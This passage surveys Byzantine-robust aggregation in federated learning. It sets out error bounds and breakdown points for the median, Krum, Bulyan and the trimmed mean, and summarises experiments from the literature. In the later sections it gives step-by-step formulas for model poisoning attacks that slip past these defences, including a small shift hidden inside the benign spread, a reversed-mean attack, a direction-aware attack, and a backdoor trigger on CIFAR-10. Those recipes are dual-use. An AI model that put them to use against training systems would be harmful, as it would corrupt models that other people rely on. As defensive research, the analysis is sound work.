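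The harm this does depends on the size of the benign clients' step. If their values centre on −0.5 instead of 0, the median with eight malicious clients is −0.18, so training slows down. With 16 it is 0.17, and the parameter moves the wrong way. With 31 it is 1.57, so the parameter moves the wrong way by about three times the size of the correct step.

Adding clients does not remove the error if the malicious share stays the same. When 20 percent of the clients are malicious, the median sits at the 62.5th percentile of the benign values, which is 0.32 standard deviations above their centre whether there are 32 benign clients or 32,000. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) makes the same point about robust rules in general. Its definition allows an expected squared error of up to $c\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\delta$ is the malicious share, $\rho$ measures how much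 benign updates differ from one another, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. This allowed error stays positive even with infinitely many clients. At the tolerated maximum, extra benign clients increase the median's error, because attackers can push the median to the largest benign value. For normally distributed values, the largest is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the centre with 1,000 benign clients, compared with 2.07 with 32.

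More data per client helps if all clients draw from the same distribution. An update that averages over 100 times as many examples has a tenth of the standard deviation, so the attacker can move the median only a tenth as far. Yin and colleagues describe the remaining error as an unavoidable consequence of guarding against malicious clients.

### Models with many parameters

The attacker can push every parameter at once, so if the median moves by $s$ in each of $d$ parameters, the combined vector moves by $s\sqrt d$. For a model with a million parameters, the distances in the example become 320, 670 and 2,070 standard deviations with 8, 16 and 31 malicious clients. A typical benign update is about 1,000 standard deviations from the centre. With 31 malicious clients, the tolerated maximum, the median is about twice as far from the centre as that, and the server would do better to use any single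 benign client's update if it could identify one.

According to Chang and colleagues, ignoring constant factors, the error grows as $\sigma\frac mn\sqrt d$ for the median, $\sigma n\sqrt d$ for Krum and $\sigma\sqrt d$ for Bulyan, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation in one parameter. All three contain $\sqrt d$, so larger models are easier to damage.

According to this list, the median's error is proportional to the malicious share, which is roughly right for small shares but badly wrong near one half. When the number of malicious clients in the example rises from 8 to 31, their share grows by a factor of about 2.5, from 20 to 49 percent, but the shift grows by a factor of 6.5. Theorems often exclude this region by requiring a margin. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) requires $2(1+\epsilon)m \le n$, where $\epsilon>0$ can be arbitrarily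 small but must stay constant as the number of clients grows. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 100 clients, the theorem covers 45 malicious clients instead of 49.

### The error that no rule can avoid

The median is not unusual in this respect. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ from the previous section compares the squared error of a rule with the spread of the benign updates, meaning their average squared distance from their own mean. (It contains no $d$, but the spread itself grows with $d$.) Bareilles and colleagues define a rule's coefficient as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the guarantee holds, and state that for every rule it is at least

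$$\frac{m}{n-2m}.$$

An example with 100 clients, of which up to 40 may be malicious, shows where this comes from. Suppose 60 clients send 0 and 40 send 1. The 60 that sent 0 could be the benign ones. Their updates would then have no spread, so a robust rule must return 0. But 40 of those 60 could be malicious, which would make the benign clients the other 20 that sent 0 and the 40 that sent 1. Their mean is 2/3, but the rule still returns 0, so the squared error is 4/9. Their spread is $\frac13\cdot\frac23=\frac29$, and the error is twice that, as the formula predicts. The malicious clients send the same value as 20 of the benign clients, so no filter for unusual updates could catch them.

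Bareilles and colleagues also narrow down the coefficients of Krum and Multi-Krum. They use the version of Krum with one more neighbour, which has a guarantee for every $m<n/2$. For 100 clients, with Multi-Krum averaging $n-m$ updates, their formulas give the following ranges.

| Malicious clients out of 100 | Minimum for any rule | Krum | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
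| 40 | 2 | 4.5 to 17.5 | 2 to 17.3 |
| 49 | 24.5 | 24.5 to 149 | 24.5 to 149 |

With ten malicious clients, Multi-Krum has a clearly better guarantee than Krum because it averages 90 updates instead of picking one. With 49, the ranges for the two rules are the same. An experimenter who compares the rules only at the tolerated maximum might find no difference between them, even if they differ a lot under a smaller attack.

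A coefficient of 24.5 means that the output can be almost five times as far from the benign mean as the benign updates typically are. This is the worst case over all possible benign updates, and the error may be smaller with real ones. With 32 benign and 31 malicious clients, the smallest coefficient any rule can have is 31, which allows an error of 5.6 standard deviations, but the median moved by only 2.07 standard deviations when the benign values were normally distributed.

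### Heterogeneous data lowers the breakdown point

The coefficient $\kappa$ is defined for a given spread of the benign updates. During training, this spread depends on the current model, and when clients have different data it may grow as the model gets worse. In that case, an attacker who pushes the model away from its optimum also increases the spread, which lets the attacker push the model further.

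Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, describe this with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $\mathcal L_i(w)$ be the loss of a model $w$ on the data of client $i$, and let $\mathcal L_H(w)$ be the average loss over the set $H$ of benign clients. The clients satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every $w$,

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_i(w)-\nabla\mathcal L_H(w)\rVert^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal L_H(w)\rVert^2 .$$

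At the best model, the average gradient $\nabla\mathcal L_H$ is zero, so $G$ limits how much the benign clients' gradients can differ there. $B$ limits how fast these differences can grow as the average gradient grows.

Earlier theory mostly assumed $B=0$, which rules out even very simple problems. Suppose two benign clients train a model with one parameter $w$. One has the loss $w^2/2$, and the other has a constant loss. Their gradients are $w$ and 0, with an average of $w/2$ and a spread of $w^2/4$. The spread grows without limit as $w$ grows, so no value of $G$ can bound it when $B=0$. But the spread always equals the square of the average gradient, so $G=0$ and $B=1$ describe the problem exactly.

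The main theorem of *Robust Distributed Learning* assumes that the benign loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least $\mu$ everywhere, and that the curvature also has an upper limit. No algorithm can then guarantee a finite error unless

$$\frac mn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Even below this breakdown point, no algorithm can guarantee a model whose loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by less than

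$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{m}{n-(2+B^2)\,m}\cdot G^2 .$$

If $B=0$, the breakdown point is one half and the middle factor is again $m/(n-2m)$. With 100 clients, this factor is 0.125 if 10 are malicious, 2 if 40 are and 24.5 if 49 are, so the minimum error is 196 times as large with 49 malicious clients as with 10.

If $B=1$, the denominator is $n-3m$ and the breakdown point falls to one third. The factor is 0.14 with 10 malicious clients, 3 with 30 clients and 33 with 33 clients. With 34 there is no guarantee, although the conditions in the previous section would still allow the median to be used with up to 49.

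For convex losses, Allouah and colleagues show that $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$, which is at least 1, is always large enough. Here $L_{\max}$ is the highest curvature of any benign client's loss. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$, then $B^2=19$ and the breakdown point is 1/21, or four malicious clients in 100. The true $B$ can be much smaller, so the true breakdown point may be much higher. For neural networks, whose loss is not convex, a similar bound limits how small an algorithm can guarantee to make the gradient.

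### Why one third can be as bad as one half

The proof uses two scenarios that the server cannot tell apart, as in the argument for the limit at one half. In an example with 30 clients, 10 are malicious. Ten clients have losses minimized at a distant point $z$, ten have losses minimized at 0, and ten have almost flat losses. Every client follows the protocol, including the malicious ones.

If the ten clients with a minimum at 0 are malicious, the best model for the benign clients is close to $z$, because the flat losses hardly affect it. If the ten with a minimum at $z$ are malicious, the best model is 0. The server receives the same updates in both scenarios, so any model it chooses is far from the best model in at least one scenario. The clients with flat losses are benign in both, but their updates do not help the server choose between 0 and $z$, so it is in effect choosing between ten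 malicious clients and ten benign ones.

The value of $B$ determines how flat those losses can be. In general there are $m$ clients with a minimum at $z$, $m$ with a minimum at 0 and $n-2m$ with nearly flat losses. Suppose the clients with a minimum at 0 are malicious. Then $m$ benign clients have some gradient $g$ and $n-2m$ have a gradient near zero. The average gradient is $mg/(n-m)$, and the spread divided by the square of this average is

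$$\frac{n-2m}{m}.$$

Completely flat losses are therefore possible in the limit if $B^2\ge(n-2m)/m$, or equivalently $m/n\ge 1/(2+B^2)$. For 30 clients with 10 malicious, $(n-2m)/m=1$, so $B=1$ is enough.

The proof must also keep the disagreement at the best model within the limit set by $G$. If the nearly flat losses have curvature $1/K$, their gradient near $z$ is about $z/K$. Allouah and colleagues let $\lVert z\rVert^2$ grow in proportion to $K$, so as $K$ grows, $z$ moves further away while the gradient $z/K$ shrinks. At or above the breakdown point, they can make $K$, and with it the error, as large as they like. Below it, $K$ has a maximum, so the error in the theorem is finite.

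### How close known rules come

Allouah and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent with a robust rule converges if $\kappa B^2<1$. The final loss then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{2\mu(1-\kappa B^2)} .$$

A rule with the smallest possible coefficient, $\kappa=m/(n-2m)$, would reach the theorem's breakdown point, with an error at most four times the minimum. Allouah and colleagues know of no such rule. Their best option uses nearest-neighbour mixing, a step from *Fixing by Mixing* that replaces each update with the average of its $n-m$ nearest neighbours before the server applies the median, Krum or another rule. Mixing brings $\kappa$ within a constant factor of its minimum, so the error grows at the same rate as the minimum error, but the breakdown point is still lower than the theorem's.

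The gap can be large. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, quote a bound for the trimmed mean without mixing,

$$\kappa\le\frac{6m}{n-2m}\Big(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\Big).$$

With 100 clients and $B=1$, the right-hand side is below 1 only up to $m=11$. The usual condition for homogeneous data would allow up to 49 malicious clients, and the theorem rules out a guarantee beyond 33, but this bound gives a guarantee only up to 11. The trimmed mean may well tolerate more than 11, but we can't tell from this bound.

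The factor $1-\kappa B^2$ also appears in the speed of convergence, so malicious clients may slow training as well as worsen its result. Allouah and colleagues saw this slowdown in experiments but left open whether it is unavoidable.

### Where training broke down in experiments

Allouah and colleagues tested the breakdown point with logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each of ten benign clients had images of only one digit, the most extreme heterogeneity possible. Between one and nine malicious clients used sign flipping, an attack that reverses the direction of the benign gradient. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing with one of the median, the trimmed mean, Krum or the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates).

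All four failed at around one quarter malicious clients, well short of one half. The exact point is uncertain. No run had exactly one quarter, since three malicious clients make up 23 percent of the total and four make up 29 percent. The failure point is above one quarter according to the main text, but slightly below it according to the appendix.

A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$, but the experiment does not establish that $B^2$ is 2 for this data. Measuring $B$ exactly would require checking every possible model, and Allouah and colleagues checked only 101 models on a line between the trained model and a distant one. For each number of malicious clients, they also considered only values of $B$ small enough for the theorem to give a finite error, so their estimate cannot show that the malicious share is above the breakdown point. The result supports the claim that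 heterogeneity lowers the limit, but it is weaker evidence for the formula.

The limit also depends on the task. In another experiment, seven benign clients with one data point each trained a linear regression alongside three malicious clients, 30 percent of the total. Training succeeded under four different attacks. With 20 benign clients on the same dataset, the theoretical error bound exceeded the loss before training once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, so the bound was useless as a prediction. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof, and point out that the measured loss rose in much the same way as the bound.

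The proof of the lower bound allows the point $z$ to be arbitrarily far away, so the benign gradients at the starting model can be arbitrarily large. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) shows that an algorithm can beat the bound if the size of those starting gradients has a known limit, which is often realistic. In its method, the server clips the longest $\lfloor 2m(n-m)/n\rfloor$ gradients to the length of the next longest one. The server always clips at least $m$ gradients, so afterwards no malicious gradient is longer than the longest benign one.

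The clipping threshold has to adapt to the gradients in each round. In a test with ten benign and three malicious clients, a fixed threshold worked against sign flipping but failed completely when the malicious clients trained on false labels. Adaptive clipping helped most near the breakdown point and with very heterogeneous data. It did not help in the worst case when training started from a bad model.

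### Assuming the wrong number of malicious clients

So far the server has known $m$. In practice it has to assume a value $\hat m$, and Chen, Zhang and Huang analyse what happens when $\hat m$ is wrong.

If $\hat m$ is too low, the damage can be unlimited. Suppose 12 benign clients send 0 and four malicious clients send 1,000, but the server trims only three values from each end. One malicious value remains among the ten being averaged, so the result is 100. By sending a larger value, the attacker can make this error as large as they like. Chen and colleagues prove that for some rules, though not all, training can then diverge for every starting model and every constant step size. The median, for instance, is not affected because it doesn't use $\hat m$.

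If $\hat m$ is too high, the server ignores benign clients whose data is unusual. Suppose all 16 clients are benign, 12 send 0 and four send 1, and the server uses a rule that is robust to four malicious clients. The 12 could be the only benign clients, so the rule must return 0, although the true average is 0.25. The four clients with different data have no influence on the model. Chen and colleagues show that in general the coefficient is at least

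$$\frac{\hat m}{n-m-\hat m}\qquad\text{for } \hat m\ge m .$$

With 100 clients and $\hat m=49$, this is 0.96 if no clients are malicious, 1.2 if ten are and 24.5 if 49 are. Preparing the server for the maximum therefore causes some damage even without an attack, but most of the growth near the limit comes from the malicious clients.

Krum with nearest-neighbour mixing has a coefficient of at most 84 times this minimum, so the formula shows how the error grows but not its size. For training as a whole, the lower and upper bounds on the squared gradient differ by a factor of 7,560. The analysis also assumes $B=0$, so it does not cover the lower breakdown point for heterogeneous data.

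In their experiment, 16 clients trained the neural network ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. The server used the trimmed mean with every $\hat m$ from 0 to 7. Either none or four of the clients were malicious, and the malicious ones sent random noise. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent, for very heterogeneous data and for data that was nearly the same on every client.

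| Assumed number $\hat m$ | No malicious clients, heterogeneous | No malicious clients, nearly homogeneous | Four malicious clients, heterogeneous | Four malicious clients, nearly homogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When the data was heterogeneous, setting $\hat m$ one client too low was nearly as bad as having no defence. Setting it too high did much less harm. Raising $\hat m$ from 4 to 7 under attack lost 11 points with heterogeneous data and 2 points with nearly homogeneous data. This supports erring on the high side when choosing $\hat m$, at least when the clients' data is similar.

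On heterogeneous data, accuracy fell from 65.6 to 43.4 percent when the server was configured to tolerate seven malicious clients ($\hat m = 7$) but there were none. Experiments must use the same $\hat m$ with and without the attack to keep this 22-point loss out of the measured attack impact.

With heterogeneous data and $\hat m=4$, accuracy was six points higher with the four malicious clients than without them. This is probably because the trimmed mean always removes eight values per parameter, so it discards fewer benign ones when many of the eight are noise. Random noise is thus a poor test of a correctly configured trimmed mean, and the experiment provides little evidence about deliberate attacks. It also never used more than four malicious clients, although the rule tolerates seven out of 16.

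### When the tolerated maximum is the worst case

For a single rule with a fixed $\hat m$, the worst case the guarantee covers is the maximum tolerated number of malicious clients. An attacker who controls more clients than an attack needs can let the rest follow the protocol, so extra clients never weaken the best attack. A particular attack may still do less damage with more clients if it uses them badly, so a low impact at the maximum is reassuring only if the attack is strong.

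Comparing different rules at their own maxima is less fair. With 100 clients, the coefficient that no rule can beat is 0.46 at Bulyan's maximum of 24 malicious clients, 12 at Krum's 48 and 24.5 at the median's 49. This bound is 53 times as high at the median's maximum as at Bulyan's. If Bulyan comes out ahead in such a test, it may be because its guarantee covers fewer malicious clients. A fairer comparison would also test all the rules against the same number of malicious clients.

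A maximum computed for homogeneous data is too high whenever $B^2>n/m-2$. For 49 malicious clients out of 100, this happens at $B\approx0.2$, so even slight heterogeneity can remove the median's guarantee at its maximum. For Bulyan's maximum of 24 malicious clients, the general limit allows $B$ up to about 1.5, although Bulyan's own breakdown point may be lower. It may be that no rule has a guarantee at 49 percent on heterogeneous data, so a rule that fails there has not necessarily violated its guarantee. Because $B$ is hard to measure, an experimenter can learn more by increasing the number of malicious clients step by step and recording where training fails.

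## Experiments: attacks whose strength depends on the number of malicious clients

A guarantee limits the damage that malicious clients can do, but an attacker still has to find updates that cause that damage. Early tests of the robust rules used weak attacks. Krum withstood a reversed gradient scaled to a large norm in tests by Blanchard and colleagues, and the median withstood false labels in tests by Yin and colleagues.

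Three papers instead designed malicious updates around the aggregation rules. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) hides a small shift inside the normal spread of the benign updates. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) sends a negative multiple of the benign mean. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the update that pushes the model back the furthest. All three attacks get stronger as the number of malicious clients grows, but the papers chose that number in different ways.

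| Paper | Clients | Malicious clients | Tolerated maximum of the rules attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues | 51 | 12, or about 10 in one test | Bulyan 12, Krum 24, trimmed mean 25 |
| Xie and colleagues | 25 | 12 against the median, 11 against Krum | Median 12, Krum 11 |
| Fang and colleagues | 100 | 20 by default | Krum 48, trimmed mean and median 49 |

Baruch and colleagues write their number of clients as 51 = 4·12 + 3, which meets Bulyan's condition with equality, so 12 is the most malicious clients Bulyan tolerates. They don't explain the choice of 12, but this is almost certainly the reason. The stricter rounding that Chang and colleagues use would give a maximum of 11. For Krum and the trimmed mean, 12 is about half the maximum. Xie and colleagues test both of these rules at their maximum, and Fang and colleagues use about two fifths of the maximum.

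### A Little Is Enough: a shift inside the benign spread

Baruch and colleagues assume that the benign values of each parameter follow a normal distribution, the same for every client. The attacker can therefore estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$ from the malicious clients' own data, without seeing the benign updates. Every malicious client then sends

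$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j .$$

The shift is upwards in every parameter, whichever way the benign clients are moving. It is small in each round, but the attacker repeats it every round.

To choose $z$, the attacker counts clients. With 51 clients, the median is the 26th lowest value. If 12 clients are malicious and all send the same value above the mean, that value is the median as long as 14 benign clients have even higher values, because this leaves only 25 benign values below it. In general the attacker needs

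$$s=\Big\lfloor \frac n2+1\Big\rfloor-m$$

benign clients further out than the malicious ones. There are $n-m$ benign clients, so the largest $z$ that leaves $s$ of them further out on average satisfies

$$\Phi(z)=\frac{n-m-s}{n-m},$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For 12 malicious clients, the right-hand side is 25/39, which gives $z\approx0.36$. For 24 it is 25/27, and $z\approx1.45$.

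The February 2019 version of *A Little Is Enough* has $(n-s)/n$ on the right-hand side instead. This counts the malicious clients among those that might be outliers, so it overstates how far the attacker can go. A referee's report on the paper's NeurIPS review page gives the formula with $n-m$.

| Malicious clients out of 51 | Benign clients needed further out | $z$ with $n-m$ | $z$ with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
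| 5 | 21 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.86 | 1.19 |
| 24 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.76 |
| 25 | 1 | 1.77 | 2.06 |

Doubling the number of malicious clients from 12 to 24 makes the shift four times as large. It also improves the attacker's estimate of the mean, whose standard error is $\sigma_j/\sqrt m$. With 12 clients, the standard error is 0.29 standard deviations, nearly as large as the shift, and with 24 it is 0.20.

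Baruch and colleagues say that enough benign clients will be further from the mean than the malicious value "with high probability", which is too strong. In their worked example, 24 of 50 clients are malicious and $z=1.75$, so at least two of the 26 benign clients must be more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of this is about 28 percent for each parameter, or about 60 percent with the corrected formula. This matters less than it seems, because when too few benign clients are further out, the median is a benign value just below the malicious one.

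Against the median alone, a small shift gives the attacker no advantage over a large one. If the 12 malicious clients sent a huge number instead, the median would be the 26th lowest of the 39 benign values, about 0.39 standard deviations above the mean. With 24 malicious clients, it would be about 1.56 standard deviations above. Both shifts are slightly larger than the formula gives. The small shift is useful because the same update can also get past rules that detect distant updates, so the attacker does not need to know which rule the server runs.

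### Why the small shift defeats Krum and Bulyan

Suppose the $d$ parameters are independent and all have standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two benign updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, since both deviate from the mean. The squared distance between a malicious update and a benign one is about $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$. If $z$ is below 1, the malicious update is closer to the benign updates than they are to each other.

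Identical copies add to this advantage, as in the earlier examples of Krum, because they fill $m-1$ of the $n-m-2$ places among a malicious client's neighbours. When $z$ is at least 1, the malicious update has the lower score if

$$(n-2m-1)(1+z^2)<2(n-m-2).$$

For 51 clients, this allows $z$ up to 1.36 with 12 malicious clients and up to 4.9 with 24. Krum therefore lets the attacker shift the model much further than the median does, especially when the number of malicious clients is near the most Krum can tolerate. Even three malicious clients are enough at $z=1$. Real updates don't fit these assumptions exactly, and Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected the malicious update with 12 malicious clients at $z=1.5$, above the 1.36 limit.

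Bulyan tolerates at most 12 malicious clients out of 51, or 24 percent. It first uses Krum to select 27 of the 51 updates. If all 12 malicious updates are selected, they make up 44 percent of the second filter's input. (Baruch and colleagues give 48 percent, which fits the version of Bulyan that selects 25.) The attacker then needs only two of the 15 remaining benign updates to be further from the mean than its own, so the formula gives $z\approx1.1$ instead of 0.36.

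### What the shift did to accuracy

Baruch and colleagues first measured how much harm a given shift does by having every client shift its parameters with no defence in place. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

| Shift $z$ on all clients | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
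| 1 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A change of half a standard deviation was enough to halve the accuracy on CIFAR-10. These figures are for small networks from 2019. The ResNet-20 in the previous section reached 80 percent accuracy on the same images, and a more accurate model may respond differently to the attack.

With 12 malicious clients and $z=1.5$ on MNIST, Krum did worst, followed by Bulyan and then the trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, because it dilutes the shift to 1.5 × 12/51, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The order was the same on CIFAR-10, where about 20 percent of clients were malicious and $z$ was 1. Baruch and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 66 percent with Krum, 52 percent with Bulyan, 45 percent with the trimmed mean and 28 percent with averaging. These must be relative drops, since accuracy started at only 59.6 percent, so the final accuracies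 were about 20, 29, 33 and 43 percent. The drops are measured from an undefended model without an attack, so they include any accuracy lost to the rules themselves.

On CIFAR-10, Krum lost a third of its accuracy when only 5 percent of clients were malicious. All the rules got worse as the share of malicious clients rose to about 25 percent, the most Bulyan tolerates. Baruch and colleagues did not test the higher shares that Krum and the trimmed mean tolerate.

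The values of $z$ in these tests are well above the 0.36 that the formula allows for 12 malicious clients. Baruch and colleagues chose 1.5 to leave a margin below 1.75, but 1.75 is the value for an attacker with 24 of 50 clients. The attack still works against their version of the trimmed mean, which averages the $n-2m$ values nearest to the median, because a malicious value can be among those without being the median. For normally distributed values and 12 malicious clients out of 51, the average moves by about 0.34 standard deviations at $z=0.36$ and about 0.6 at $z=1$, but only about 0.3 at $z=1.5$, where the server discards most of the malicious values. The formula is therefore a rough guide to the best shift, even under its own assumptions.

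Changes within the same narrow range could also plant a backdoor. With 12 malicious clients and changes of at most 0.2 standard deviations, a small bright square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 image made the model give the attacker's label in 81 to 95 percent of cases under the three robust rules. Accuracy on normal images fell by 4 to 8 points.

One of the NeurIPS referees asked whether showing that defences fail outside their assumptions was a tautology. The objection is partly fair, because Krum's guarantee requires the variation among benign updates to be small relative to the gradient, and the attack exploits cases where it isn't. The meta-reviewer also asked for a clearer threat model, because some of the rules may still be robust in their original setting. But a server training a real network can't control how noisy its updates are, so the failure matters in practice even if it contradicts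 no theorem. Another referee pointed out that the paper did not specify whether the 12 malicious clients in the experiments could see the others' data. If they could, the tests do not support the claim that the attack works without that knowledge.

### Fall of Empires: turning the aggregate against the gradient

Most guarantees limit the distance between the server's result and the true gradient $g$. Xie and colleagues object that training depends on direction. If the gradient has length 1 and the guarantee allows an error of 2, the server's result could be $-g$, and the model would get worse while the guarantee held. They therefore require the expected result to have a non-negative inner product with the gradient,

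$$\langle g,\ \mathbb E[A(u_1,\dots,u_n)]\rangle\ge0 .$$

Their attacker sees all the benign gradients, takes their mean $\bar g$ and has every malicious client send $-\epsilon\,\bar g$. Under plain averaging, the result is

$$\frac{b-\epsilon m}{n}\,\bar g,$$

which points the wrong way once $\epsilon>b/m$. With 12 of 25 clients malicious, $\epsilon$ only has to exceed 1.08. With five, it has to exceed 4.

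A robust rule does not average all the clients' gradients, so the right size of $\epsilon$ depends on how the rule treats outliers. For the median, Xie and colleagues analyse the case they call worst, $n-2m=1$. If the true gradient is positive in some parameter, very low malicious values push the median down to the smallest benign value. If that value is negative, the parameter moves the wrong way. In their example, three benign clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, while the mean of the benign values is 0.1.

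According to their theorem, the attack succeeds if $|g_j|<\sigma/\sqrt{b-1}$ in every parameter, where $\sigma$ is the minimum standard deviation of the benign values. This condition eventually holds, because the gradient approaches zero as training converges while the noise remains. However, the theorem as stated has exceptions. If each of 13 benign clients sends 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, the condition holds, but the median can't be negative because it lies within the benign range. For normally distributed values, the condition is much stricter than necessary. The smallest of 13 values is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the attack works whenever the gradient is smaller than that, but the theorem covers only gradients below 0.29 standard deviations.

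With fewer malicious clients, the gradient must be closer to zero before the attack works. An attacker with 20 percent of the clients can move the median by about 0.32 standard deviations, so they may not be able to reverse a parameter until late in training.

**Krum** needs the opposite choice, a small $\epsilon$. Its worst case is $n-2m=3$, where it counts $m+1$ neighbours. A malicious client has $m-1$ identical copies, so only two benign clients contribute to its score. Xie and colleagues assume that no benign update is further from the mean than the length of $\bar g$, which limits the malicious score to $2(2+\epsilon)^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. If the benign updates are also at least $\epsilon\lVert\bar g\rVert$ apart, every benign score is at least $(b-2)\,\epsilon^2\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$. Krum therefore selects the malicious update if

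$$b>\frac{2(\epsilon+2)^2}{\epsilon^2}+2 .$$

This requires more than 20 benign clients for $\epsilon=1$, 52 for $\epsilon=0.5$ and 884 for $\epsilon=0.1$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the attack often works with far fewer benign clients.

In another example, six benign clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients send −0.1. Krum scores each value using its four nearest neighbours. The malicious value scores 0.0244 and the lowest benign score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1 and the server takes a step in the wrong direction. If the malicious clients send −0.25 instead, their score rises to 0.135 and Krum returns 0.14.

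### Tests at the maximum on 25 clients

Xie and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and started the attack only after the model had made some progress. In each round, they randomly chose which clients were malicious, 12 when testing the median and 11 when testing Krum. They repeated each run ten times and published the results as curves, without a table of final accuracies.

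The median failed with both positive values of $\epsilon$ tested, 0.1 and 10. The smaller value works because 12 of the 25 clients send the same malicious value, so the median equals that value whenever at least one benign value is below it and at least one is above. This condition holds for most parameters, and for those the server adopts exactly what the attacker sent.

For the same reason, training got stuck when the malicious clients sent zeros ($\epsilon=0$). The median is then zero for every parameter where the 13 benign values differ in sign. If just five of the 25 clients sent zeros, the median would be zero only when 8 to 12 of the 20 benign values were negative. When the malicious clients sent ten times the mean in the correct direction, the median withstood the attack.

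Krum failed at $\epsilon=0.1$, 0.5 and 1 but withstood $\epsilon=10$. This explains why Blanchard and colleagues had found Krum robust to a reversed gradient, since theirs was so large that Krum discarded it. Xie and colleagues similarly say the median withstood false labels because the malicious values probably fell on both sides of the benign ones and partly cancelled out.

The experiment is good evidence that both rules can fail even when their conditions on the number of clients hold. Xie and colleagues tested only the maximum share of malicious clients, so their results don't show whether the rules also fail at smaller shares. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* later used their attack with $\epsilon=0.1$, and the shift of Baruch and colleagues with a fixed $z=1$. When $z$ is fixed, adding malicious clients increases the number of shifted updates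 but not the size of the shift.

### Fang and colleagues: pushing every parameter backwards

The shift in *A Little Is Enough* ignores which way training is going. Fang and colleagues make that direction their objective. Let $s_j$ be 1 if parameter $j$ would increase in this round without an attack and −1 if it would decrease. Let $w$ be the model that the server would compute without the attack, and $w'$ the one it computes under attack. The attacker chooses the malicious updates to maximize

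$$s^{\top}(w-w')=\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j\,(w_j-w'_j).$$

Each term measures how far the attack moves one parameter against the direction it would move without the attack. Fang and colleagues also tried an objective that rewards deviation in any direction. It worked about as well against Krum but much worse against the trimmed mean and the median.

Against **Krum**, the attacker wants the server to select a malicious model. Fang and colleagues restrict that model to the form $w_t-\lambda s$, where $w_t$ is the current global model, so the attacker only has to find the number $\lambda$. The other malicious clients send nearly the same model to make Krum more likely to select it. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$, simulates Krum, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the malicious model.

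The starting value comes from a theorem that shows how the attack depends on $m$. The malicious model has $m-1$ supporters, so it must be close to only $n-2m-1$ benign ones. With 100 clients, that is 59 benign models if 20 clients are malicious and three if 48 are. If all the benign models are equally far apart, at distance $D$, the part of the upper limit on $\lambda$ that depends on $m$ is

$$\frac{D}{\sqrt d}\sqrt{\frac{n-m-2}{n-2m-1}} .$$

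The second square root is 1.15 with 20 malicious clients and 4.1 with 48, so Fang and colleagues' default setting is far from the strongest version of their attack.

The attack on the trimmed mean and the median requires no search. If a parameter would increase without the attack, the malicious clients send values below the lowest benign one, and if it would decrease, they send values above the highest. Fang and colleagues state that this is the best possible attack for their objective. It causes the same one-sided displacement as in the earlier example of a median with 32 benign clients, but in every parameter at once and always against the direction of training. The malicious clients draw their values from just beyond the benign range to avoid sending obvious outliers.

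An attacker who can't see the benign models has to estimate the direction and the range. In the attack by Fang and colleagues, the malicious clients first train honestly, and the attacker estimates the direction from their models' average. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker then sends values between three and four standard deviations from that average. With 80 benign clients and normally distributed values, such a value has a 90 to 99.8 percent chance of falling outside the benign range. For Krum, the attacker runs the search with the malicious clients' honestly trained models in place of the unknown benign ones.

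### Results with 20 of 100 clients

Fang and colleagues used four datasets: MNIST, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients (CH-MNIST) and a small set of breast tumour measurements. They divided the clients into one group per class and gave each training example a 50 percent chance of going to the group for its class, which made the data moderately heterogeneous. The server knew the true number of malicious clients and configured its rule for that number. The table gives the attack impact in percentage points, first for an attacker who sees only the malicious clients' data and then for one who sees everything.

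| Dataset and model | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 58 / 66 | 11 / 40 | 6 / 16 |
| MNIST, neural network | 64 / 66 | 8 / 17 | 22 / 26 |
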